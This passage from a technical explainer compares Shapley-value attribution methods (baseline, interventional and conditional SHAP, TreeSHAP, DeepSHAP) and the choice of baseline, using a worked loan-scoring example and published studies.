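Conditional SHAP thus gives a positive attribution to x₂, a feature the model never uses. This violates the Dummy axiom for the model, but the game-theoretic version still holds because x₂ changes the value function. Whether this behaviour is desirable depends on whether the user is asking about the model's formula or about the information in the features.

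### When the value functions agree

Averaged-baseline Shapley is the same quantity as interventional SHAP. The word "interventional" comes from causal inference, where an intervention sets a variable to a value by force instead of waiting to observe it. Here the present features are set to their explained values and the others keep the distribution they have in the data. As Chen and colleagues point out, this is an intervention on the numbers that enter the model, not on the applicant's actual debt. For a background set D with |D| rows, the value function is

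v(S) = (1/|D|) × Σ f(x_S, x'_rest), summed over all rows x' in D.

Each term in the sum is the Baseline Shapley value function for one row. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of coalition values with fixed weights, so applying it to a mean of value functions gives the mean of their attributions. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* gives this proof.

In the loan example, suppose the background set consists of baseline A and a second applicant, baseline B, who has debt 5, three late payments and region code 4. B's score is 25. The explained applicant's attributions for debt and late payments are 9 and 6 against A, and −11 and 4 against B. The averages are −1 and 5, which add up to 4. This equals the explained applicant's score of 18 minus the mean background score of 14.

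A linear model needs only one baseline. If f = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, the attribution of feature i against the baseline x' is wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ). Averaging over the background set replaces x'ᵢ with the feature's mean, so the result is the same as for a single baseline made up of all the feature means. This holds even if the features are correlated. (Lundberg and Lee's version of this result prints the constant φ₀ as b. It should be the mean output, b + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ], or else g does not reproduce f(x).)

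The shortcut fails for the risk score, which contains a product. The mean of A and B is an applicant with debt 3 and two late payments, whose score is 12. With this baseline, the attributions are 0 and 6 instead of −1 and 5. The mean applicant's score is lower than the mean score of 14 because B has both more debt and more late payments than A, and the product adds extra points for that combination.

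Averaged-baseline Shapley and Conditional SHAP agree when the features are independent. Conditional SHAP averages f(x_S, X_rest) over the rows in which X_S = x_S. Under independence, the absent features have the same distribution in those rows as in the whole data, so restricting the average to those rows doesn't change it. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two methods' averages are equal for every coalition S, so the attributions are equal too. In the copied-feature example, if x₂ were a coin flip independent of x₁, both methods would give attributions of 1/2 and 0.

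Lundberg and Lee's 2017 framework starts from the conditional expectation, and baselines enter through two optional simplifications. Assuming that the features are independent turns the expectation into an average over background values. Assuming that the model is also linear turns that average into a single model output, with every absent feature set to its mean. Both simplifications are exact when their assumptions hold and approximate otherwise.

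Sundararajan and Najmi also show that Baseline Shapley is a limiting case of Conditional SHAP for any model and any baseline. They construct an artificial population in which each feature independently takes its explained value with a small probability ε and its baseline value otherwise. Given the present features, the absent ones almost certainly take their baseline values. With baseline A and an ε of 1 percent, the loan attributions are 8.94 and 5.97, and they approach 9 and 6 as ε shrinks. The two methods therefore differ in the population they assume, and the population Baseline Shapley assumes is usually very different from the lender's records.

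Shuffling the data to make the features independent gives another quantity. Quantitative Input Influence, a Shapley-based method from 2016, draws each absent feature separately from its own column, so one hybrid input can combine values from several rows. Sundararajan and Najmi compare this with averaging over real rows for the model x₁ · x₂, again with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally likely and (1, 1) as the explained input. The mean output over the real rows is 0.5. Shuffling also creates the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose outputs are 0, which lowers the mean to 0.25. The attributions must add up to the explained output, 1, minus the mean, so they total 0.5 with real rows (0.25 per feature) and 0.75 with shuffling (0.375 per feature). Averaging over real rows breaks only the link between absent and present features, while shuffling also breaks the relationships among the absent features.

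### KernelSHAP and LinearSHAP

Chen and colleagues classify 24 algorithms by how they remove features. They count five that use a single baseline, eight that average over a background set and nine that try to estimate conditional expectations. The other two are general estimators from game theory that work with any value function.

KernelSHAP works for any model. It evaluates coalitions and fits the additive formula g to their values by weighted least squares. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the fitted coefficients equal to the Shapley values. With n features, a coalition of size s has the weight

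(n − 1) / ( C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ),

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces g to match both exactly. In the loan example with baseline A, the other six coalitions all have a weight of 1/3. The coefficients have to add up to 15, and the ones that best fit the six remaining scores are 9, 6 and 0, the same attributions as before.

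The regression works for any value function. The library's version, KernelExplainer, takes values for absent features from a background set that the user must supply, so it estimates averaged-baseline Shapley. If the set has one row, the result is Baseline Shapley with that row as the baseline. The SHAP documentation mentions a single reference value as an option for larger problems.

Two settings of KernelExplainer can change the result considerably. Since version 0.47, it selects ten features by default before the final fit and gives any others zero, even if they affect the output. A user who wants the full set of Shapley values has to change this setting. The other setting, the link function, matters for models that return probabilities. The default link leaves the output unchanged. With the "logit" link, the program averages the probabilities over the background set before converting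 to log-odds, so the result differs from the average of the Baseline Shapley attributions in log-odds unless the set has only one row.

Other programs for arbitrary models also compute values relative to a background set. The SHAP library's SamplingExplainer, which extends Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 algorithm, does so "under the assumption of feature independence", according to the SHAP documentation. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features.

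For linear models, LinearSHAP needs no regression or sampling. The SHAP documentation gives each feature's attribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background mean. For the copied-feature model, this is 1 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. LinearExplainer can optionally account for correlations, in which case it estimates the Conditional SHAP values, which are 1/4 for each feature here. Chen and colleagues describe this version as assuming that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, so it is biased for data that don't.

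### TreeSHAP with and without background data

A decision tree sends each input down a series of branches to an output, and an ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. TreeSHAP uses this structure to avoid evaluating every coalition separately. It has two versions, which compute different quantities.

Interventional TreeSHAP takes a background set and computes averaged-baseline Shapley exactly for that set. With one background row, it computes Baseline Shapley. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background set because it uses the model's stored counts of how many training rows went down each branch. When the tree splits on a present feature, the method follows the explained input's branch, and when it splits on an absent feature, the method follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training rows.

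Chen and colleagues class the path-dependent version as a biased estimate of Conditional SHAP. In the copied-feature example, the tree has a single split, on x₁, and half of the training rows go each way. When only x₂ is present, the method still weights the two branches equally, even though x₂ = 1 means that x₁ = 1. It therefore attributes 1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, whereas Conditional SHAP attributes 1/4 to each.

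In larger trees, the order of the splits affects the attributions. Suppose a model returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Of ten training rows, four are (0, 0), four are (1, 1), one is (0, 1) and one is (1, 0). Both the model and the data treat the two features alike, and for the explained input (1, 1), averaged-baseline Shapley and Conditional SHAP each give 0.3 to both features. The results of path-dependent TreeSHAP depend on which feature the tree splits on first:

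| Present features | Conditional expectation | Tree that splits on x₁ first | Tree that splits on x₂ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of x₁** | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| **Attribution of x₂** | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Four of the five rows with x₂ = 1 also have x₁ = 1, so the expected output given x₂ = 1 is 0.8. But if the tree splits on x₁ first, the method weights the branches at that split by their shares of all ten rows, which are equal. It uses information from features higher in the tree about lower ones, but not the reverse. Sundararajan and Najmi report that when they asked Lundberg what the method assumes, he said the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". That distribution can differ between trees in an ensemble.

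TreeExplainer's current default is "auto", which, according to the SHAP documentation, selects the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Before version 0.47, the default was "interventional". Omitting the background data can therefore change which quantity is computed, although both are called SHAP values. In the ten-row example, the omission would change the attributions from 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.45 and 0.15, or to 0.15 and 0.45. Only the interventional version can explain probabilities or the model's loss.

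### DeepSHAP and the layout of the network

DeepSHAP explains neural networks and builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both the explained input and a baseline. At each unit, DeepLIFT splits the change in the unit's output among its inputs, then divides each input's share by the change in that input to get a multiplier. It multiplies these along each path from a feature to the network's output and adds the products to get the feature's overall multiplier, much like the chain rule of calculus. The feature's attribution is this overall multiplier times the feature's change from the baseline.

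The 2017 version of DeepSHAP used the mean input as its only baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* argues that using the mean is correct only for linear models, and instead averages the attributions over many baselines. The current DeepExplainer also takes a background set and, according to the SHAP documentation, "integrates over these samples", so its target is averaged-baseline Shapley.

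For each baseline, however, the result only approximates the Baseline Shapley values. The 2021 version uses a rule called Rescale, which divides the change in a unit's output among its inputs in proportion to their weighted changes. For example, suppose a unit returns x₁ + x₂ − 2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the explained input (5, 1), its output rises from 0 to 4. Rescale divides the 4 in the ratio 5 to 1, which gives 3.33 and 0.67. Baseline Shapley gives 3.5 and 0.5, because switching x₂ to 1 adds 1 to the output if x₁ is 5 and nothing if x₁ is 0, and the method averages the two.

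Even with the exact Shapley formula at every layer, two networks that compute the same function can still get different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with x₁ · x₂ · x₃, where every feature is 1 in the explained input and 0 in the baseline. One network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃. Working backwards, the layer-by-layer method gives half of the output to x₃ and half to the product x₁ · x₂, then divides the second half equally between x₁ and x₂. The attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Another network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, which changes the attributions to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Baseline Shapley gives 1/3 to each feature for both networks because it depends only on the function they compute.

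The network's layout thus has the same effect as grouping features under the Owen value, except that the user does not choose the groups. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* acknowledges that DeepSHAP can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. It suggests using DeepSHAP for debugging and for very large models, and using exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions where these are feasible.

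### Names in papers and software

The label "SHAP values" alone does not identify the value function, and several other names refer to the same quantity. The table shows which names usually correspond. If the background set has one row, any program in the library that averages over that set computes or estimates Baseline Shapley.

| Name | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, BShap, B-Shap, Baseline SHAP | Baseline Shapley |
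| Random Baseline Shapley (RBShap), marginal Shapley or SHAP, interventional Shapley or SHAP | Averaged-baseline Shapley |
| SHAP values as Lundberg and Lee define them, Conditional Expectations Shapley (CES), conditional Shapley, observational Shapley | Conditional SHAP |
| Quantitative Input Influence, "product of marginals" | Average over independently shuffled features |
| DeepLIFT | Layer-by-layer approximation of Baseline Shapley |
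| KernelExplainer, SamplingExplainer, *kernelshap* in R | Averaged-baseline Shapley, exact or estimated |
| LinearExplainer, "interventional" | Averaged-baseline Shapley, equal to Baseline Shapley with the mean as baseline |
| LinearExplainer, "correlation_dependent" | Estimate of Conditional SHAP |
| TreeExplainer, default with background data | Averaged-baseline Shapley, exact for the background set |
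| TreeExplainer, default without background data | Approximation of Conditional SHAP that depends on the layout of the trees |
| DeepExplainer | Layer-by-layer approximation of averaged-baseline Shapley |

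## Whether to replace absent features or condition on the present ones

Baseline Shapley and averaged-baseline Shapley replace absent features without regard to the present ones, while Conditional SHAP conditions on the present ones. The results can differ when features are correlated. Features in a lender's records usually are correlated; for example, people with large debts tend to miss more payments. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which approach gives the right attributions for correlated features.

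### The case for replacement

Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditioning because it can credit a feature that the model never uses, as in the copied-feature example. One of their concerns is that this could mislead fairness audits. If a lender is not allowed to use a field and its model ignores it, an auditor who sees a large attribution for that field could wrongly conclude that the model depends on it.

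Conditioning can also make a helpful feature look harmful. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y, and the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers. Conditional SHAP violates Demand Monotonicity here because it gives y about 16.1 for the input (1, 0) but about −7.9 for (1, 1), although the second output is one point higher. The attribution of y mostly reflects the information y gives about x. In these data, x is always 1 when y = 0 but can be 0 or 1 when y = 1.

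*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends replacement with a causal argument. A lost job might cause both debt and late payments, but only the entries in the applicant's record cause the model's output. To find the effect of the debt entry, the user should change it and leave the other entries alone. The average score of all applicants with a debt of 3 doesn't isolate that effect, because it also reflects how many payments those applicants tend to miss.

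In the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for interventions, with Y as the model's output, the argument gives

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

The right-hand side is the value function of averaged-baseline Shapley. The only causal knowledge it requires is that the inputs cause the output, so we don't need to know how debt and late payments affect each other. We also don't need to estimate a conditional distribution. Janzing and colleagues consider this average the correct quantity rather than an approximation to the conditional expectation, and they wrote partly to discourage others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

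Sundararajan and Najmi object that averaging can violate Symmetry. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and each feature is independently 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90 percent of records and x₂ in only 10 percent, the input (2, 2) gets attributions of 0.1 and 0.9, even though the model treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value explains more of the distance from the average output, which seems right. The example doesn't favour either replacing or conditioning, because the two give the same attributions when features are independent.

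### The diabetes study and exact matching

Sundararajan and Najmi used a public dataset of 442 diabetes patients to test conditioning. The dataset has ten features (age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements) and a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, on three quarters of the data. The model explained 35 percent of the variance and used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. When they computed attributions for 20 patients, conditional SHAP gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

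Part of this result comes from how they estimated the conditional expectation. They averaged the model's output over the patients who exactly match the explained patient on the present features. With continuous measurements, the explained patient may be the only match. In that case v(S) equals f(x) for every coalition except the empty one, whose value is the mean output. As in the copied-feature example, whichever feature comes first in an order then gets the whole difference between f(x) and the mean, so averaging over orders gives all the features equal shares.

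The loan example shows how misleading the equal shares can be. Suppose the lender's file holds only the explained applicant and baseline applicants A and B. Their scores are 18, 3 and 25, with a mean of 15.33. The explained applicant's debt, late payments and region code all differ from those of the other two. Exact matching therefore gives each feature a third of the 2.67 difference between the applicant's score and the mean, or 0.89, including the region code, which the model ignores. Averaging the Baseline Shapley attributions over the same three rows gives −0.67 for debt, 3.33 for late payments and 0 for the region code.

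When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, all ten features received identical attributions. They then counted patients as matches if a value lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. This reduced the problem, but the attributions depended on this tolerance, and they saw no principled way to choose it.

The equal split is a defect of exact matching. The expected score of all borrowers with a debt of 3 is well defined even if a particular file contains only one of them. The study therefore shows how badly exact matching, the crudest estimator, behaves, but not how much credit a good estimator would give the seven features the model doesn't use. Those features would still get some credit wherever they are correlated with the three it does use.

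### Does conditioning break Linearity?

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that Conditional SHAP violates Linearity, but their example doesn't support this. Nearly all of its data are split equally between (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the explained input, (5, 5), is extremely rare. One model returns y², another returns x, and a third returns their sum. Since 5 is a unique value in both columns, each feature gets half of the total:

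| Model | Output minus mean output | Attribution of x | Attribution of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| y² | 22.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| x | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| y² + x | 26.5 | 13.25 | 13.25 |

The attributions add up, since 11.25 + 2 = 13.25. The paper reaches a different conclusion because it changes the list of features between calculations. It explains y² with y as the only feature, which gives y 22.5, and explains x with x as the only feature, which gives y nothing. It then explains the sum with both features, which gives y 13.25 instead of 22.5.

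Linearity always holds when the list of features and the distribution are fixed, because the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations, and the Shapley formula preserves sums. The paper also reports large failures of Linearity for an ensemble of two small trees. The same mismatch would explain these failures if the paper's calculation explained each tree using only the features in that tree.

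The example does reveal a real weakness: conditional attributions depend on which features the user includes, even if the model doesn't use them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show this with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, without changing the model, the conditional method gave it credit and the importance of the other features fell. Replacement gave it zero.

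### Inputs that never occur

The argument for conditioning is based on the hybrid inputs that replacement creates. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, drew wide attention to this issue, now called the off-manifold problem. Real records occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and replacement often produces hybrids outside it. Training gives a model no information about such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but the Shapley formula gives these outputs the same weights as any others.

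*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses a test model to show how much damage this can do. Each record contains an age and a life stage (young, middle or older) determined by that age. The model returns 1 if the age is above 50 and 0 otherwise. If the two fields contradict each other, it adds a penalty that depends on the life stage. No real record triggers the penalty.

Suppose the penalty for a life stage that doesn't match the age is 3 for "middle" and 4.5 for "older". The model outputs 1 for the explained applicant, who is 63 and "older", and 0 for the baseline, which is 35 and "middle". It outputs 4 for the hybrid (63, middle) and 4.5 for the hybrid (35, older). Baseline Shapley gives age the average of 4 and −3.5, which is 0.25, and life stage the average of 4.5 and −3, which is 0.75. Life stage therefore gets three quarters of the credit, even though the output depends on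 age alone for every person who could exist.

Nobody would build this model on purpose, but a neural network or a large ensemble of trees could behave this way to a milder degree without anyone noticing. A linear model cannot behave this way, because its slopes are the same everywhere. Conditional SHAP, if computed exactly, is unaffected because its value function uses only records that can occur.

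This immunity is incompatible with Dummy, as the copied-feature example shows. The data in that example contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a model that returns x₁ and a model that returns x₂ have the same output for every record. A method that considers only possible records must therefore give both models the same attributions. Dummy requires zero for x₂ in the first model and zero for x₁ in the second, so both attributions would have to be zero in both models. But for the input (1, 1) they must add up to 1/2. A model "never uses" a feature if changing that feature alone would never change the output, and in these data changing one feature alone produces an impossible record.

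### Each side's standard of truth

Experiments have not settled the dispute, because each side has measured errors against its own definition of the true attribution. Janzing and colleagues ran simulations with three and ten correlated features, and a test on 10,299 records of smartphone sensor data. In the sensor test, they picked four of the 561 features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Replacement came closer than conditioning to the true attributions, but they defined a feature's true attribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is what replacement computes for a linear model.

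Aas and colleagues report the opposite result, that accounting for dependence brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values, but they take the conditional values as the true ones. Both sets of experiments show how far apart the two quantities are, but they don't establish which one a user should want.

### The model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend replacing absent features to find out how a particular model behaves ("true to the model"), and conditioning on the present ones to learn about the world from the model ("true to the data").

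A simulated model from their paper returns x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. Every feature has a mean of 0, and the explained input is (1, 1, 1). Replacing absent features gives attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, conditioning on the present features gives 1, 2.4 and 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, the attributions of x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5, because conditioning shares credit between features that carry the same information.

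For the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their means. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the ranking from replacement than with the ranking from conditioning. This had to happen because, in a model that is linear in log-odds, setting a feature to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly the attribution that replacement assigns to it. The experiment is therefore better read as an illustration of what these attributions are good for. It also changes one feature at a time, which a real applicant may be unable to do.

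The second experiment is more informative because the correct answer doesn't depend on either method. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, chose 40 of the genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by their average attribution under each method. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 true genes than replacement did. A Lasso model tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it may drop the true one. Conditioning still gives a dropped gene some attribution because it is correlated with genes the model kept, whereas replacement gives it none.

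The researchers then trained an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and explained it by replacing absent features. This recovered the true genes about as well as conditioning had. Fitting the model took seconds, whereas estimating the matrices for conditioning took six hours on a laptop. For scientific discovery, the choice of model can thus achieve some of what people have expected from the attribution method.

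Conditioning still cannot separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes and colleagues, 2020) does this by intervening on the real-world features, which requires a diagram of what causes what. In the copied-feature example, if x₁ is the cause and x₂ its copy, changing x₂ would not change x₁, so the attributions are 1/2 and 0, as under replacement. If x₂ is the cause, they are 1/4 each, as under conditioning. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) makes such values easier to compute, but the user still has to supply or learn the diagram, which is unknown for most datasets.

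Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, make a more general case for conditioning. They argue that replacement overemphasizes a model's algebra at the expense of the statistical structure of the data. They also point out that a reader cannot tell from their preferred version's attributions alone whether two features duplicate or reinforce each other. In the copied-feature example, learning either feature alone raises the expected output by 1/2, and so does learning both. The joint effect is therefore −1/2, which is split equally, so each feature gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

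As a check, they suggest using the same data to train an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature. If it is as accurate as the original model, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. But by their own theorems, passing this check doesn't guarantee trustworthy explanations when features are correlated. For example, the copied-feature model is additive, yet its conditional attributions still contain the negative joint effect.

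### Estimating the conditional expectation

Replacement needs only the model and some records. Conditioning needs an estimate of v(S) for every coalition, and the survey by Chen and colleagues describes several ways to get one. Matching on similar values, such as heights within 0.025 feet of 5.879 feet, works for one or two features, but few records are similar on ten features at once. Another option is to assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. The expected values of the absent features are then

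μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S),

where μ stands for the means and Σ for the covariances. For a linear model, the user can put these expected values straight into the model. For other models, the user has to draw many samples from the conditional distribution and average the outputs.

Regression can estimate the conditional expectation v(S) without modelling the distribution. v(S) is the number c that minimizes the average of (f(X) − c)² over records that match the given values of the features in S, so a regression trained with squared error to predict the model's output from those features estimates v(S). The user can train a separate regression for each coalition, or one "surrogate" that accepts any subset of the features. Frye and colleagues tried a surrogate and a generative model that produces plausible values for the absent features. According to the survey, the surrogate was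 easier to train and more accurate.

Separate regressions tend to be more accurate still, but eight features already require 254 of them. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new dataset as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, so the user only has to give it different columns for each coalition.

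Olsen and Christensen first tested TabPFN on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, where they could calculate the true conditional values. They used 1,000 records for training, explained predictions for 250 others and varied the correlation between neighbouring features from 0 to 0.9. Methods that assume a normal distribution did best, as expected, but did notably worse on data with a different distribution. TabPFN beat the generative methods at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. Across the simulations and five real datasets, it was the most accurate method in most cases. In the others, it was slightly less accurate than the best method but took a fraction of the time. Methods based on decision trees remained slightly more accurate for models whose output jumps.

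At least for small tables, this weakens the old objection that nobody can estimate conditional values well. The study covered only datasets with few enough features to evaluate every coalition. A user with real data also has no direct way to measure the error, because the true conditional expectations are unknown. With replacement, by contrast, the user can calculate v(S) exactly for a given background set.

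### Ruling out impossible hybrids

A middle option is to keep replacement but forbid hybrids that break a known rule. Lee and colleagues do this for data from relational databases, where many rules are explicit. For example, if age determines life stage, a coalition that contains age also fixes life stage, while the other fields still come from the background records. The method collects such rules from the database's structure, the query that produced the table, and the data.

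In the age and life-stage test, KernelSHAP broke the rule in 31.8 percent of its coalitions and ranked life stage above age more often as the penalty grew. An estimated version of Conditional SHAP broke it in 4.8 percent, and ManifoldShap, which is designed to keep hybrids close to the observed data, in 5.1 percent. RelShap never broke it and always ranked age first. The comparison is a little unfair to Conditional SHAP. Even with a perfect estimator, it would give life stage some credit because life stage carries information about age.

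Lee and colleagues applied the method to nine datasets and four types of model. On average, between 64 and 74 percent of the coalitions in standard calculations broke at least one rule, even when they counted only rules in which some fields determine another. Enforcing the rules often changed which three features ranked highest. On real data, though, the new ranking isn't necessarily better, and they have not tested the explanations on users.

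The compromise also violates Dummy. If a model used life stage and ignored age, fixing the age would still fix the life stage, so age would get credit. The rules that the program finds in the data can also be coincidences. If every applicant in a small file has a different total of transactions, that total appears to determine everything else about them, and the problem with exact matching returns. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this risk and expect users to inspect the list of rules.

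### Choosing by purpose

The proposal of Chen, Janizek and colleagues holds up reasonably well as a working rule, with an extra row for questions about real-world changes:

| Question | Approach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which entries moved this model's output, and by how much? | Baseline or averaged-baseline Shapley | The model's behaviour on impossible hybrids |
| Does the output carry information about a field the model does not use? | Conditional SHAP | Poor estimates, and credit for harmless correlations |
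| Which measurements deserve further study? | Conditional SHAP, or replacement with a model that spreads its weights | Credit for features that merely accompany a cause |
| What would happen if someone changed a feature in real life? | Causal Shapley values | A wrong causal diagram |

The reasons a lender gives a declined applicant belong in the first row. They explain which of the applicant's entries led this model to decline the application, so a reason that names a field the model doesn't use would be false. An audit for hidden discrimination needs the first two rows together. If the model doesn't use a protected characteristic, replacement gives that characteristic zero attribution even when postcode and income act as proxies for it. Conditional SHAP can reveal the connection, but so can checking how strongly the output correlates with the characteristic, and neither proves that the model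 treats anyone unfairly.

The rule is weakest when one person has several of these questions at once. A declined applicant wants to know what the model did and what to do next. An attribution of 9 points for debt answers the first question, but it doesn't help much with the second if paying off the debt would leave no money for next month's bills and cause another late payment.

The rule also assumes that the user can tell a question about the model from a question about the data, which is hard when the model's behaviour on impossible records is in doubt. If there is enough compute, it helps to calculate both versions over the same records. If they agree, the choice hardly matters for that input. A difference usually indicates a group of correlated features, which the user can switch as one block or replace with fewer, more independent features before explaining any outputs.

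## Choosing the baseline

The Shapley formula divides the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for the baseline. To explain why an applicant scored 18, the user therefore has to choose a score to compare it with, such as 3 or 12, and then find an input that has that score and that readers will accept as a fair comparison.

In the loan example, the applicant has debt 3, four late payments and a score of 18. The attributions depend heavily on the baseline:

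| Baseline (debt, late payments) | Baseline score | Total to divide | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), all zeros | 0 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| (1, 1), baseline A | 3 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| (3, 1), same debt as the applicant | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (5, 3), baseline B | 25 | −7 | −11 | 4 |

Debt is the main contributor compared with baseline A, contributes nothing compared with someone who has the same debt, and lowers the score compared with baseline B. All of these attributions are correct. Debt's attribution of −11 with baseline B means that owing 3 instead of B's 5 lowers the score by 11 points. It doesn't mean that debt reduces risk, because in this model the score never falls when debt rises.

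Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, derive a formula for models of this kind that shows exactly where the baseline enters. For the risk score it gives:

- debt: (applicant's debt − baseline debt) × (2 + the average of the two late-payment counts)
- late payments: (applicant's late payments − baseline late payments) × the average of the two debts

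The first factor determines the sign, so the attribution for debt changes sign when the baseline debt passes 3. The second factor depends on the other feature. If baseline A had three late payments instead of one, the attribution for debt would rise from 9 to 11, even though neither person's debt had changed. Late payments get an attribution of 6 against both (0, 0) and A, but it is 4 × 1.5 against (0, 0) and 3 × 2 against A.

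If a feature has the same value in the baseline and the explained input, its attribution is always zero, whatever the model, because switching it leaves the hybrid input unchanged. The region code also gets zero, but because the model never uses it. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to see the baseline values next to the attributions.

In more complicated models, the baseline values of other features can also change the sign. Sudjianto and Burakov built a simulated credit model in which having a young credit file raises the risk for people who use little of their credit limit and lowers it for people who use a lot. The attribution for file age is the difference in "youth" between the two files, multiplied by

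0.6 − 1.7 × (applicant's utilization + baseline utilization).

This factor changes sign when the two utilizations add up to about 35 percent. So, with the same file ages, a young file counts against an applicant who uses 20 percent of their limit if the reference applicant uses 10 percent, but in their favour if the reference applicant uses 50 percent.

### Zeros, means and percentiles

All zeros is the simplest baseline, and it works well when zero means something is absent. A person with no debt and no late payments could exist, and comparing the applicant with that person accounts for the whole score of 18. Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service for building and running models, uses all zeros by default.

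An all-zeros baseline can mix favorable and unfavorable values. A credit history of zero months belongs to a newcomer, whom lenders usually consider risky, so an all-zeros applicant would combine a perfect repayment record with the shortest possible credit history. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data were prepared. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani et al., 2020) points out that the all-zeros input is the average input if the features have been standardized, meaning rescaled to have a mean of zero. The same software default can therefore represent a debt-free person in one project and an average person in another.

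Izzo and colleagues also object that a zero baseline hides the effect of yes-or-no features coded as 1 and 0. If a lender's model codes having no guarantor as 0 and penalizes it, the missing guarantor never gets any attribution. One earlier remedy is to use the data row furthest from the explained input as the baseline, so that as many features as possible differ. Izzo and colleagues reject that too, because it ties the explanation to the particular dataset. Such a baseline is also usually an extreme case, which is hard to justify as a comparison.

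A mean or median baseline is useful for explaining how a case differs from a typical one. For yes-or-no fields, the mean is an impossible value, such as 0.3 when bankruptcy is recorded as 0 or 1. For skewed fields such as income, it is higher than most people's values. The median avoids both problems, but taking each field's median separately can still produce a combination that no real person has, such as an age and a number of years in work that are incompatible.

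Lenders commonly use a reference at or near the maximum of each field, according to Nair and colleagues, who consider percentiles such as the median more reasonable. A reference with the best possible value in every field seems particularly unhelpful if the model's risk always moves in the expected direction, because nearly every field then counts against every applicant, even one the lender approved.

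### Inputs at the decision boundary

If someone will use the model's output to make a decision, a natural baseline is an input for which the decision could go either way. Izzo and colleagues call the output at that input the neutrality value. For a model that returns probabilities, they set this value to 0.5 and look for a baseline that produces it. The attributions then add up to the difference between the explained output and the neutrality value.

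Suppose the lender declines applicants who score above 12. The total to divide is then 18 − 12 = 6. But many different applicants score exactly 12:

| Baseline with a score of 12 | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 6 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 0 | 6 |
| (4, 1) | −4.5 | 10.5 |
| (6, 0) | −12 | 18 |

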